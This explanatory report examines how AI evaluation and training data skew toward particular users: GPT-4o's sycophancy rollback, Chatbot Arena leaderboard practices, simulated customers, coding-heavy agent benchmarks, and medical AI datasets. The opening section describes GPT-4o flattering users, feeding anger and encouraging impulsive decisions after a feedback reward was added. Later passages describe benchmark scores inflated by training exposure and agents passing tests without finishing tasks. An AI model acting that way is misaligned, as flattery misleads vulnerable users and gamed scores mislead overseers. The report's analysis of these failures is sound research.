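On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By April 27, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

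OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. They included better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses."

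Adding a signal can have this effect even when the main signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' clicks average 0.6 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the developer multiplies the click averages by a weight w and adds them to the main signal, the totals are 1.0 + 0.6w and 0.8 + 0.9w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds two-thirds.

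Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. However, its standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The company sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI did not separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, and it said only that the clicks likely played a role. It also did not publish who had clicked. Frequent raters may have liked flattery more than other users did, as in the example of the 1,000 raters. In that case, counting each person once would have helped. But the approval in the A/B test suggests that ordinary users also liked the flattery, at least for a few days. If so, the mistake was treating momentary approval as a sign that an answer was good for the person, and reweighting would not have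 corrected it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. The new tests and the power to block a launch are the most promising changes because they do not depend on who volunteers. A voluntary trial will attract people who enjoy testing chatbots, and long-term satisfaction can be measured only among users who stay. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to notice how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and these were the users who could be harmed most by a model that agreed with them.

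### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as an academic project, lets anyone type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used to train reward models. Companies advertise their models' ranks, and the press reports them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (April 2025) analyzed about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some large companies had tested many versions in private and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this conflict of interest.

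Picking the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because some score high by luck. If 27 identical versions each had a chance error of about 10 points, the best would score, on average, about 20 points above its true level. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, puts the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says that it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. On the Arena's scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of contests, a small edge that could still decide the order of two closely matched models.

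The two sides also disagreed about who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of it and Google's 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena objected that the share for open models was 40.9%, because the lower figure leaves out models whose weights anyone can download but whose training is not fully open. Singh and colleagues had reported those models separately, at 29.7%. The two open groups together received 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure, so the dispute is mainly about which models count as open.

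These shares matter because a company can train on the requests and votes its models receive. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result does not show a gain of that size in human votes. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the experiment is still good evidence that a model can learn to do well on the kinds of requests Arena visitors make.

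LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company, and that larger laboratories submit more versions because they develop more. It promised to mark retired models clearly. If a company tests more than ten versions at once, LMArena will label the winning version's score provisional until 2,000 new votes come in. The critics had asked for more, including a limit on private versions and publication of every score.

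LMArena also defended private testing as a way for companies to find their best model. That is true only if the voters want what other people want. A company that tests 27 versions and keeps the winner has chosen a model that suits people who visit a website to compare chatbots, even if luck played no part in the result. The critics' five main recommendations would make the contest fairer to companies, but none of them concerns who votes.

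### Tribunals, newsrooms and classrooms

Some of the most consequential uses of chatbots produce very few messages. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) describes interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about language models in law, journalism and education. People in the Global South tended to use the models for more ambitious tasks, often where lawyers, teachers or journalists were scarce, while those in Europe, North America and Oceania were more cautious.

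Singapore's small-claims tribunals use a chatbot to explain how to file documents, since no lawyers take part. A user may ask it three questions in a lifetime and lose a claim because of one wrong answer. A sample of a million ordinary messages might contain no questions like these, and if the tribunal's chatbot runs on a business account, the developer does not train on its conversations by default.

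Other interviewees used models in ways that call for specific tests. Legal professionals in Singapore and Qatar use them to translate interviews and documents, so an error can end up in the record of a case. An AI tutor in the United Arab Emirates translates lessons between English and Arabic and turns them into audio for students with disabilities. Journalists in India use models to write routine weather reports, which readers may use to make plans. In Mexico, one teacher had students check ChatGPT's answers to math and physics questions. But some schools there have only one computer, and their students hardly appear in any log.

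The interviews average just over two per country, so they show that such uses exist but not how common they are. The regional contrast is also rough, because Singapore, Qatar and the Emirates are rich and staff shortages may not explain what happens there. The finding about developers is more informative. Some assess harms outside the United States, but no company that Popken and Raman spoke with reported evaluating harms in many countries at once.

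### Software in place of users

Testing a chatbot that carries out tasks requires a user who can reply to it, and developers increasingly use another language model as that user. In τ-Bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, a model plays a customer by following written instructions, such as to return one item and change the address on another order. The agent being tested talks with this simulated customer and edits a database of orders. It succeeds if the final database is exactly right and its replies include the required information.

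Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with real ones. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then sorted the tasks into six levels by the agent's success rate, from 0% to 100%, and chose three tasks from each level. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent. Most groups had about 40 members.

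To measure how well the simulation predicted real results, the researchers calculated

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with humans at difficulty level i, sᵢ its rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ the share of human attempts at that level. Zero would mean a perfect match. The results for participants aged 18 to 34 were:

| Participants | Success with real users | Calibration error |
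|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the gap between the two American groups was significant and grew with age. Overall, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for education and experience with AI. They recruited only White speakers of SAE and only Black speakers of AAVE, so they cannot fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

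The simulation matched real users better on average than on particular tasks. The selection of tasks fixed the simulated success rate at 50%, and the rate with all American participants was 45.2%. But on the tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of real Americans, and where the simulated rate was 60%, the real one was 39.0%. Chance explains some of this mismatch. On a task with a true success rate of 20%, the agent has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks were easier than their simulated results suggested. Chance in how the tasks were sorted cannot explain the gap between dialects, since every group drew from the same 18 tasks.

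The simulated customers also used polite expressions such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. When Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. Real participants more often misunderstood the instructions or followed only part of them. A developer who relied on simulation would therefore work on the agent's mistakes and neglect its ability to handle unclear requests. The comparison may somewhat overstate how often real customers contribute to failures, because the participants were acting out written errands, whereas real customers know what they want.

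Changing the simulator can also change the score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Telling the simulated customers to be less polite brought their results closer to those of the groups the simulation had matched worst, but a developer can make that adjustment only after seeing how real people do.

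The study tested one fairly old agent, in one kind of shop and only in English, and newer agents may cope better with varied ways of writing. Repeating it would not be expensive, since about 340 people took part for 35 to 40 minutes each, a little over 200 hours in all. Cost is therefore a weak reason for testing a customer-service agent only on simulated customers.

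## Software developers: the work that AI agents are tested on

AI *agents* are language models that work through a task in steps, for example by searching files, running commands and correcting their own output. Developers test them on computer programming more than on any other kind of work, and only a little on retail customer service. Programmers are a small and well-paid part of the workforce, but their work produces unusually good data.

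### From a bug report to a graded task

Programmers keep shared code in a *repository*, which stores the files and every change to them. Anyone can read the public repositories on GitHub. When users find a fault, they describe it in an *issue* and discuss it there. A programmer then proposes a fix in a *pull request*, often adding tests, which are short programs that check whether the code works. Anyone can therefore copy the problem, the discussion, the solution and often the tests from one place. Lawyers and nurses leave no comparable public record because most of their files are confidential, and no program can check whether their advice was good.

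Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built a benchmark from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular repositories written in the Python language:

1. They kept the pull requests that a project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests.
2. They ran those tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept a case only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.
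3. The model receives the issue, about 195 words on average, and the code as it stood before the fix, about 438,000 lines.
4. The model writes a change to the code. Software applies the change and runs the tests that used to fail, along with others (a median of 51) that check whether the rest of the program still works. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

The answers can be graded without anyone reading them. In 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues also collected 19,000 issues and fixes from 37 other repositories to train a model, so the training data and the test came from the same source. Researchers have since extended the approach to more programming languages, issues that include images, and longer tasks, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026).

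Only about 2.5% of the original pull requests became tasks. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and better tested, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how agents perform on neglected code or the private code that most employers hold.

Public answers can also leak into training data. On SWE-bench Verified, a more reliable subset, top scores rose from around 20% in August 2024 to over 80% by early 2026, according to the software blog tianpan.co (2026). OpenAI stopped using the test for its leading models, and the blog quotes it as saying that gains "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark." The scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from leaked answers and how much from better models, though the blog attributes all of it to gaming.

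Even in software, an agent can pass tests without finishing the job. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that puts agents in a simulated company where requirements are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflict. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check a fix but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. Part of that gap may be arithmetic. If an assignment had six independent tests and an agent had a 63% chance of passing each, it would pass all six only 6% of the time.

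### Software's share of the tests

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the American labor market. The researchers sampled 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks, usually no more than 300 per benchmark. They used a language model to match each sampled task to the relevant entries in O\*NET, the US government's catalog of occupations and the work they involve. Human checkers agreed with about nine in ten of the matches they reviewed. The counts below come from *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study by the education company DeepLearning.AI, and the last column is calculated from them.

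| Occupation group | Matched test tasks | US workers | Total yearly pay | Test tasks per million workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 5.2 million | $564 billion | 1,658 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | $870 billion | 175 |
| Management | 676 | 11.0 million | $1,326 billion | 61 |

Computing has 27 times as many test tasks per worker as management, and 30 times as many per dollar of pay. Its percentage shares of test tasks and employment are less certain, though it is heavily overrepresented whichever figures are right. Wang and colleagues give a total of 19,179 matches, which would make computing's share 45%. But the same total would make management's share 3.5%, whereas they report 1.4%. They also put computing at 7.6% of US employment, but its 5.2 million workers are closer to 3% of American employees.

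The count gives a rarely used benchmark the same weight as one that every company advertises, and the sampling limit shrinks the largest benchmarks most. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a different method and finds less uneven coverage. It counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more test questions. The 29 public benchmarks it examines cover 208 of 923 occupations, including 29 of 36 in computing, 33 of 48 in business and finance, and five of seven in law, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupation. Because the threshold is only five questions, most law occupations can count as covered even if law has very few tests. Mercor recruits professionals to produce data for AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to point out gaps.

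### Tests built from other professions

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, selected occupations by their economic importance instead of by the data available. It covered the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output and, within each sector, the occupations with the highest total pay among those whose work is at least 60% digital. Professionals in the resulting 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Other experts then compared unlabelled documents, one by a model and one by a human. In 2025, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

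This kind of marking is slow. Each comparison took more than an hour, and the team made nine for each of 220 tasks, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours, or a year's work for one person. Two experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) has since added 83 tasks for 36 more occupations, only two or three per occupation.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, such as an animation, a product design or a set of architectural drawings. The researchers collected 240 projects, mostly by buying finished work from freelancers. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

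In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Six months after the launch, scores were still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

An automation rate on this index covers only some kinds of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require contact with the client or work in a team, and including them would probably have lowered the score. They also left out content writing because AI could already do much of it, and including it would have raised the score. Most legal work was too confidential to include. Back-end programming, the part of software that users never see, was missing because evaluators could not view it in a web browser. Ease of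 checking therefore affected this benchmark too, in this case by excluding some programmers' work.

### Jobs that even the broader tests leave out

Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index includes manual work. Wang and colleagues added two benchmarks of physical tasks but found that the written instructions for such tasks are often as simple as "pick up trash." The household footage that companies buy from gig workers may eventually support better tests of housework. Care is harder to test because much of its value lies in how one person treats another, and GDPval excludes communication between people. Testing an agent on a nurse's paperwork would not show whether it would notice that a patient was frightened.

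Weighting the tests by employment or pay would not fully correct the focus on software developers. Both GDPval and Wang and colleagues rely on a US government wage survey that omits the self-employed, household employees and unpaid family workers, so it does not count a street vendor, a live-in nanny or a woman who looks after her father. About two billion people worldwide, more than half of all workers, have informal jobs. Many of them may use an AI agent to draft a loan application or plan a week of care, but none of the benchmarks surveyed would measure how often it failed them.

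### Why software came first

Data availability is the simplest explanation for why AI agents are tested on software development, but digital records alone are not enough. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet few tests cover it. Most of those records are private, so a shortage of public data could still explain the lack of tests. Law is a better comparison, because courts publish many judgments and legal tests are still scarce.

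That points to ease of checking, which is also the explanation Wang and colleagues favor and call "methodological convenience." Easy checking matters even more in training, where a developer can reward an agent each time its code passes. If training takes 100,000 attempts, software can mark them all automatically, while experts who needed an hour for each would take about 50 working years.

Customers' willingness to pay is another plausible explanation for the focus on software. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* cites an Anthropic analysis in which software development accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's public API. However, customers use agents where agents already work well, so these figures do not show whether demand or capability came first. When SWE-bench appeared, the best model could solve only one in 50 of its tasks,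 too few to sell as a replacement for a programmer's work, although companies already sold code-completion tools. Managers also have a larger total payroll than software developers, so payroll size did not determine which work came first. Demand probably explains why companies kept improving agents at software better than it explains why researchers started there.

AI developers also know programming, so they can judge a coding task without hiring anyone. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that developers stick closely to work they know. It matched instructions for agents on GitHub to 748 occupations and found that the instructions covered nearly the full range of occupations, even though the contributors were mostly technically sophisticated early adopters. Familiarity may still matter for tests, because writing instructions for a bookkeeping agent is easier than knowing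 whether it kept the books properly.

Finally, AI companies want agents that can do AI research, which is largely programming. This motive is more likely to affect which skills companies pay to train than which tests academics publish. A few of the 43 benchmarks test machine-learning research directly, but SWE-bench, which university researchers built, tests repairs to ordinary software.

Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

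- **Data or checking:** If someone published thousands of contracts with lawyers' corrections, and legal tests soon multiplied, data had been the obstacle. If the tests appeared only once automatic graders were reliable, checking had been. GDPval's experimental grader already agreed with experts 66% of the time in 2025.
- **Demand:** The dates of tests, training programs and sales in each occupation would show whether customers led or followed.
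- **Familiarity:** Accountants and programmers could each write tests of accounting, and other accountants could judge which were closer to the job.
- **AI research:** Companies' internal budgets would show how much they spend on research tasks compared with the coding work their customers buy.

For now, cheap checking has the most support as the reason software came first, with public data as a necessary condition.

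### Do coding skills carry over?

Defenders of the current tests can argue that coding is a general skill, since an agent that writes code can also clean a spreadsheet, draw a chart or build a 3D model. Wang and colleagues accept that software ability could speed up other work, and DeepLearning.AI's summary calls software engineering "an incubator" for other uses of agents.

The Remote Labor Index partly supports this. Most of its projects are outside programming, and Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that newer models generally ranked above older ones on them, even though public tests dealt mainly with software. But companies were also improving many other abilities, such as interpreting images, and may have trained models on professional work they bought privately. In 2025, agents succeeded at making interactive charts, which requires only code, and failed at tasks such as keeping a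 house's appearance consistent across 3D views. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on coding tasks and the other on an equal amount of other work, and compare them on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

An AI agent's skills may carry over to occupations without tests, as they may to languages without tests, but employers would still have to find out whether they do. Coding practice seems least likely to help with work that depends on a client's trust or a colleague's cooperation.

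### Better tools or fewer jobs

Programmers have the best-tested agents, but their employers often decide how to use those agents. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million work events from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software produced or to employment. With agents, reviewing code took longer and more changes needed revision, so part of the programmer's job moved from writing code to checking it.

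Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, argue that the evidence already contradicts predictions that AI will cause mass layoffs once it is capable enough. In their view, AI speeds up the execution of tasks, but deciding what to build and delivering it are hard to automate. They add that most other professions have more regulation to protect them. They acknowledge that individual careers may be unstable even if total demand stays strong, which an average across firms could hide. Their essay dates from June 2026, when the best scores on the Remote Labor Index were still in single digits, so it is weaker evidence about later agents.

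The freelancers who supplied work for the Remote Labor Index have less protection than salaried programmers. Mazeika and colleagues paid them $41 on average for a sample of past work, while the average project in the final set had cost $633. The freelancers were supplying a copy of work they had already sold once, so the payment was reasonable for an hour's effort. But their own clients will be among the buyers of a better agent, and can then use it for jobs such as animation instead of hiring them.

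## Patients with digital records: medical AI

Hospitals have to keep patient records confidential, so developers of medical AI train on whatever records they can get permission to use. A patient's data can reach a model only if the patient sees a doctor, the clinic stores the results in a form that software can read, and someone releases them to researchers. Each step excludes some patients, including many who badly need better care.

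### How a patient gets into a dataset

*A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to find and download every public collection of eye images. Of the 140 found, 94 were freely available, with 507,724 images in all. Another 27 were open in theory, but the links were broken or nobody replied. The other 19 required a license, an ethics committee's approval or, in one case, £2,250 plus tax. Most hospitals hold far more scans than these collections do, but researchers who can't get past such barriers tend to reuse the same few public datasets.

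Of the 94 public collections of eye images, Europe supplied 34, Asia 25, North America 16, North Africa and the Middle East nine, South America two, and sub-Saharan Africa one. Thirteen did not record a country. Khan and colleagues found no public eye images from 172 countries, which have 45% of the world's people. These counts make the supply look better than it is, because three collections hold more than half of the images. Three sets of iris scans from China, made with cameras for identifying people, account for another 18%.

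Access to care also determines which diseases appear in the collections. Clinics routinely photograph the eyes of people with diabetes, glaucoma or age-related macular degeneration. Diabetes appears in 35 collections, glaucoma in 19 and macular degeneration in 15. Together they caused about 15% of the world's blindness in 2015. Cataracts, refractive errors (which glasses correct) and trachoma caused 53%, but cataracts appear in only four collections, refractive errors in three and trachoma in one. Doctors rarely need a photograph to treat these conditions, and many people who are blind from cataracts have never reached an eye clinic.

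Only 20 of the 94 collections state whether anyone asked the patients for consent. Consent matters for privacy, but it also affects who is in the data. A study that asks for consent includes only the patients who agree, while a study with a waiver from an ethics board can use the records of everyone the hospital treated.

### Three American states, and then China

In a survey of more than 70 studies that trained diagnostic algorithms on American patients, three Stanford researchers found that the data came overwhelmingly from California, Massachusetts and New York, according to Stanford HAI's *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020). Among the studies for which the researchers could identify where patients lived, 71% used data from at least one of these states, and about 60% used no others. Thirty-four states did not appear at all. The three states have about a fifth of the country's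 population. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* reports that these figures are based on 56 studies, so the 71% represents about 40 studies.

Later reviews cover the whole world, and China has the largest share in them. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025) reviewed 390 studies of clinical models. About 32% of the models came from China, Taiwan or Hong Kong, 22% from the European Union, 18% from the United States, and only 2% from India and Pakistan together. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) covered only models already approved or in use. It found 171 studies, published up to January 2024, with enough information about the patients and the results. About 95% of the patient groups were in high-income or upper-middle-income countries, and none were in low-income ones. These reviews do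 not establish a trend because they count different things from the Stanford survey, but the poorest countries are still missing from the data.

The supply of eye images has grown. *Publication of Datasets, a Step toward Advancing Data Science* reports that another group listed 120 accessible collections of photographs of the back of the eye in 2023, compared with 54 in the 2020 review.

Information about the patients is still scarce. In *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, 84% of the studies gave no breakdown of patients by ethnicity, and 31% gave none by gender. Developers seem to report more once they test a product on new patients. *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology* found that only seven of 27 studies reported patients' ages for the training data, while 29 of 37 clinical trials and observational studies reported the ages of their patients.

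Chen and colleagues also compared the models with clinicians judging the same cases. In the country or city where developers had built them, the models were right 82.9% of the time and the clinicians 77.3%. Elsewhere, the models were right 74.1% of the time and the clinicians 76.3%, a difference that chance could explain. In lower-middle-income countries, which include India and Nigeria, the figures were 76.7% for the models and 82.2% for the clinicians. Chen and colleagues treat this as rough parity because the difference was not statistically significant, but only about eight patient groups came from these countries, too few to tell parity from a real shortfall.

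### A kidney model trained on veterans

In 2019, the AI company DeepMind published a model that warns of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Its data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), 94% of them men. The model caught 55.8% of episodes, with two false alerts for every true one. *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) notes that it caught 56.0% of episodes in men but 44.8% in women. Women had so few of the episodes that their lower rate reduced the overall figure by just 0.2 percentage points.

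DeepMind did not release the model, so Cao and her colleagues at the University of Michigan built a simpler version:

1. They took one hospital stay for each of 278,813 VA patients and summarized the patient's condition every six hours, using 1,467 variables drawn from blood tests, vital signs, drugs and medical history.
2. They labeled each summary according to how far the patient's creatinine rose in the next 48 hours. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. At stage 3, its level has more than tripled or reached 4 milligrams per deciliter. The most severe category, stage 3D, means that the patient needs dialysis.
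3. They fitted 160 decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.
4. They tested the model on VA patients they had held back and on 99,248 stays at Michigan's own hospital, where half the patients were women.
5. They then added ten trees fitted to another 33,077 Michigan stays and repeated both tests.

At Michigan, the original model predicted kidney injury of any severity about equally well for both sexes, but the gap appeared in severe cases. The table shows the AUC for stage 3 or worse, where guessing would again give 50%.

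| Model and hospital | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, VA | 71.1% | 83.9% | 12.8 |
| Original, Michigan | 76.3% | 82.7% | 6.4 |
| Retrained, Michigan | 85.5% | 88.6% | 3.1 |
| Retrained, VA | 69.1% | 82.8% | 13.7 |

Cao argues that a shortage of women cannot be the whole problem, because retraining on a balanced population would then have helped women at the VA too, and it did not. The team also selected Michigan women who resembled women at the VA in age, race, kidney disease and heart failure. The retrained model worked about as well for them as for other women at Michigan. Cao therefore suspects that the VA treats women differently in some way that affects the predictions.

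The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. Only 94 women in the VA data reached stage 3, so the fifth of patients held back for testing probably included about 19 of them. The published margin of error for these women is about six points either way, but it treats the several six-hour summaries from each woman as independent. The true margin could be twice as wide, or roughly the size of the gap. The drop from 71.1% to 69.1% is therefore no evidence that retraining harmed women at the VA. The Michigan results are more reliable because they are based on about 700 stays in which a woman reached stage 3.

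If Cao is right about the VA's care, the relevant patients would be women treated at the VA, and the model may still have been trained on too few of them. Data from women treated in Michigan would be a poor substitute.

A model trained on one sex does not always do worse on the other. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* trained models on intensive care patients of one sex, tested them on patients of the other, and found no problem with the transfer after adjusting for how common kidney injury was in each group. But the models did worse for patients aged 16 to 30.

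### Half a million volunteers and two million Danes

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung et al., 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that adapts the design of a chatbot's language model to medical histories. It treats each diagnosis somewhat like a word in a sentence, and predicts which of more than 1,000 diseases a person will have next, and when. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 members of UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about half a million British volunteers between 2006 and 2010, most of them aged 40 to 70. The volunteers are whiter, richer and better educated than the British population.

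Shmatko and colleagues tested whether the model worked for people who had not volunteered by applying it unchanged to Denmark's national health registers, which cover everyone. The average AUC across diseases was 0.67 for 1.93 million Danes, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank members. A model trained on volunteers can evidently rank the general population by risk almost as well as it ranks other volunteers.

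A model can rank people's risk correctly and still misjudge how often they will fall ill. If volunteers get a disease half as often as everyone else, a model trained on them could predict half the true risk for the rest of the population. It would still put people in the right order, so its AUC wouldn't change, but a screening program that invites anyone above a 2% risk would miss many people who should qualify. The test also covered only people aged 50 to 80 in Denmark. Because Denmark is a rich country with universal health care, the test provides little evidence about places where sick people often go undiagnosed.

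Delphi-2M also learned patterns that come from gaps in the records rather than from people's health. UK Biobank combines hospital, family-doctor and self-reported data, and some members lack one or more of these. For diseases recorded only in hospitals, the model predicts rates ten times as high, on average, for people with other hospital records as for people without any. Some of that difference is real, since people in hospital are sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that part of it comes from missing data. The model may therefore underestimate disease risk for people whose hospital records never reached the database.

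The data also understate how deadly some diseases are in middle age, because someone who died of cancer at 45, for example, could not volunteer at 60.

### Too few patients, or the wrong quantity

Adding patients from an underrepresented group to the training data can improve a model's predictions for that group. *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* trained a model on men's records to predict liver cancer. Its AUC was 0.927 for men and 0.834 for women. A model trained on women's records did worse for men, and one trained on both sexes outperformed both. Part of that advantage may come from having more records in total.

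A different fault affected an American algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm, which affected millions of patients, predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated high costs as a sign of high need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

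Suppose that an illness of a certain severity leads to $10,000 of care a year for a White patient but $7,000 for a Black patient, who has more trouble getting appointments. A program that accepts everyone with predicted costs of at least $10,000 will accept the White patient but not the Black patient. If costs rise in proportion to severity, a Black patient would be accepted only if they were as sick as a White patient whose care costs about $14,300. More records of Black patients would only make the $7,000 estimate more precise. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem either, because it compares predictions with actual spending, and the two would match.

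Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness in the patients' records, much as Allegheny's developers checked predicted removals against hospital injuries. Correcting the fault requires a different label, which is possible only where someone has measured illness directly. People who could not see a doctor have neither costs nor test results, so a model that predicts recorded illness would still underestimate their need.

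The two faults can occur together. The kidney model's label depends on the blood tests doctors order. If VA doctors tested women less often, some of their injuries would be recorded late or not at all. Researchers would then need data from more women at the VA and more regular testing of each one. Cao's data are not enough to determine whether this happened.

### When local testing and retraining are enough

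Developers can reply that no dataset will match every hospital, and that a narrow one is good enough if each hospital tests the model and adjusts it. Michigan's results support this. The original model's AUC there was only 65.5% for kidney injuries of stage 2 or worse, and adding ten trees raised it to 81.8%. In the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, Cao recommends the method to hospitals that want to use a large existing model without building their own. Wide testing is also feasible. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* tested a tool that detects brain bleeds on scans from 44 American states and reports that it performed well.

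Outside tests also catch problems that developers' own tests miss. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sells a model that predicts kidney injury. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, found that it performed worse on their patients than in Epic's own validation (*Commercial AI Tool Moderately Successful at Predicting Hospitalization-Related Kidney Injury*). Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested a kidney injury model across six American health systems and concluded that accuracy is likely to drop somewhat at a new site because risk factors differ between populations (*Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*).

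Retraining can make some predictions worse. At Michigan, the AUC for predicting kidney injury that required dialysis fell from 95.6% to 93.5%, although predictions for less severe injuries improved. Retraining may also leave in place gaps that a model acquired earlier. *Transformer models in genomics* (2026) warns that a model first trained on the genomes of people with European ancestry will do worse for others even after further training on diverse patients, but it does not test this. A hospital that retrained the care-management algorithm on its own spending data would reproduce its own inequalities in access to care.

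The method also favors large hospitals. Michigan used more than 33,000 stays to fit the extra trees and about as many to decide when to stop adding them. About 1.5% of women's stays there involved a stage 3 injury. At that rate, a hospital that admits 2,000 women a year could expect about 30 such cases, too few to measure a gap between the sexes with confidence. Hospitals could pool their records, but they would need compatible software and permission to share.

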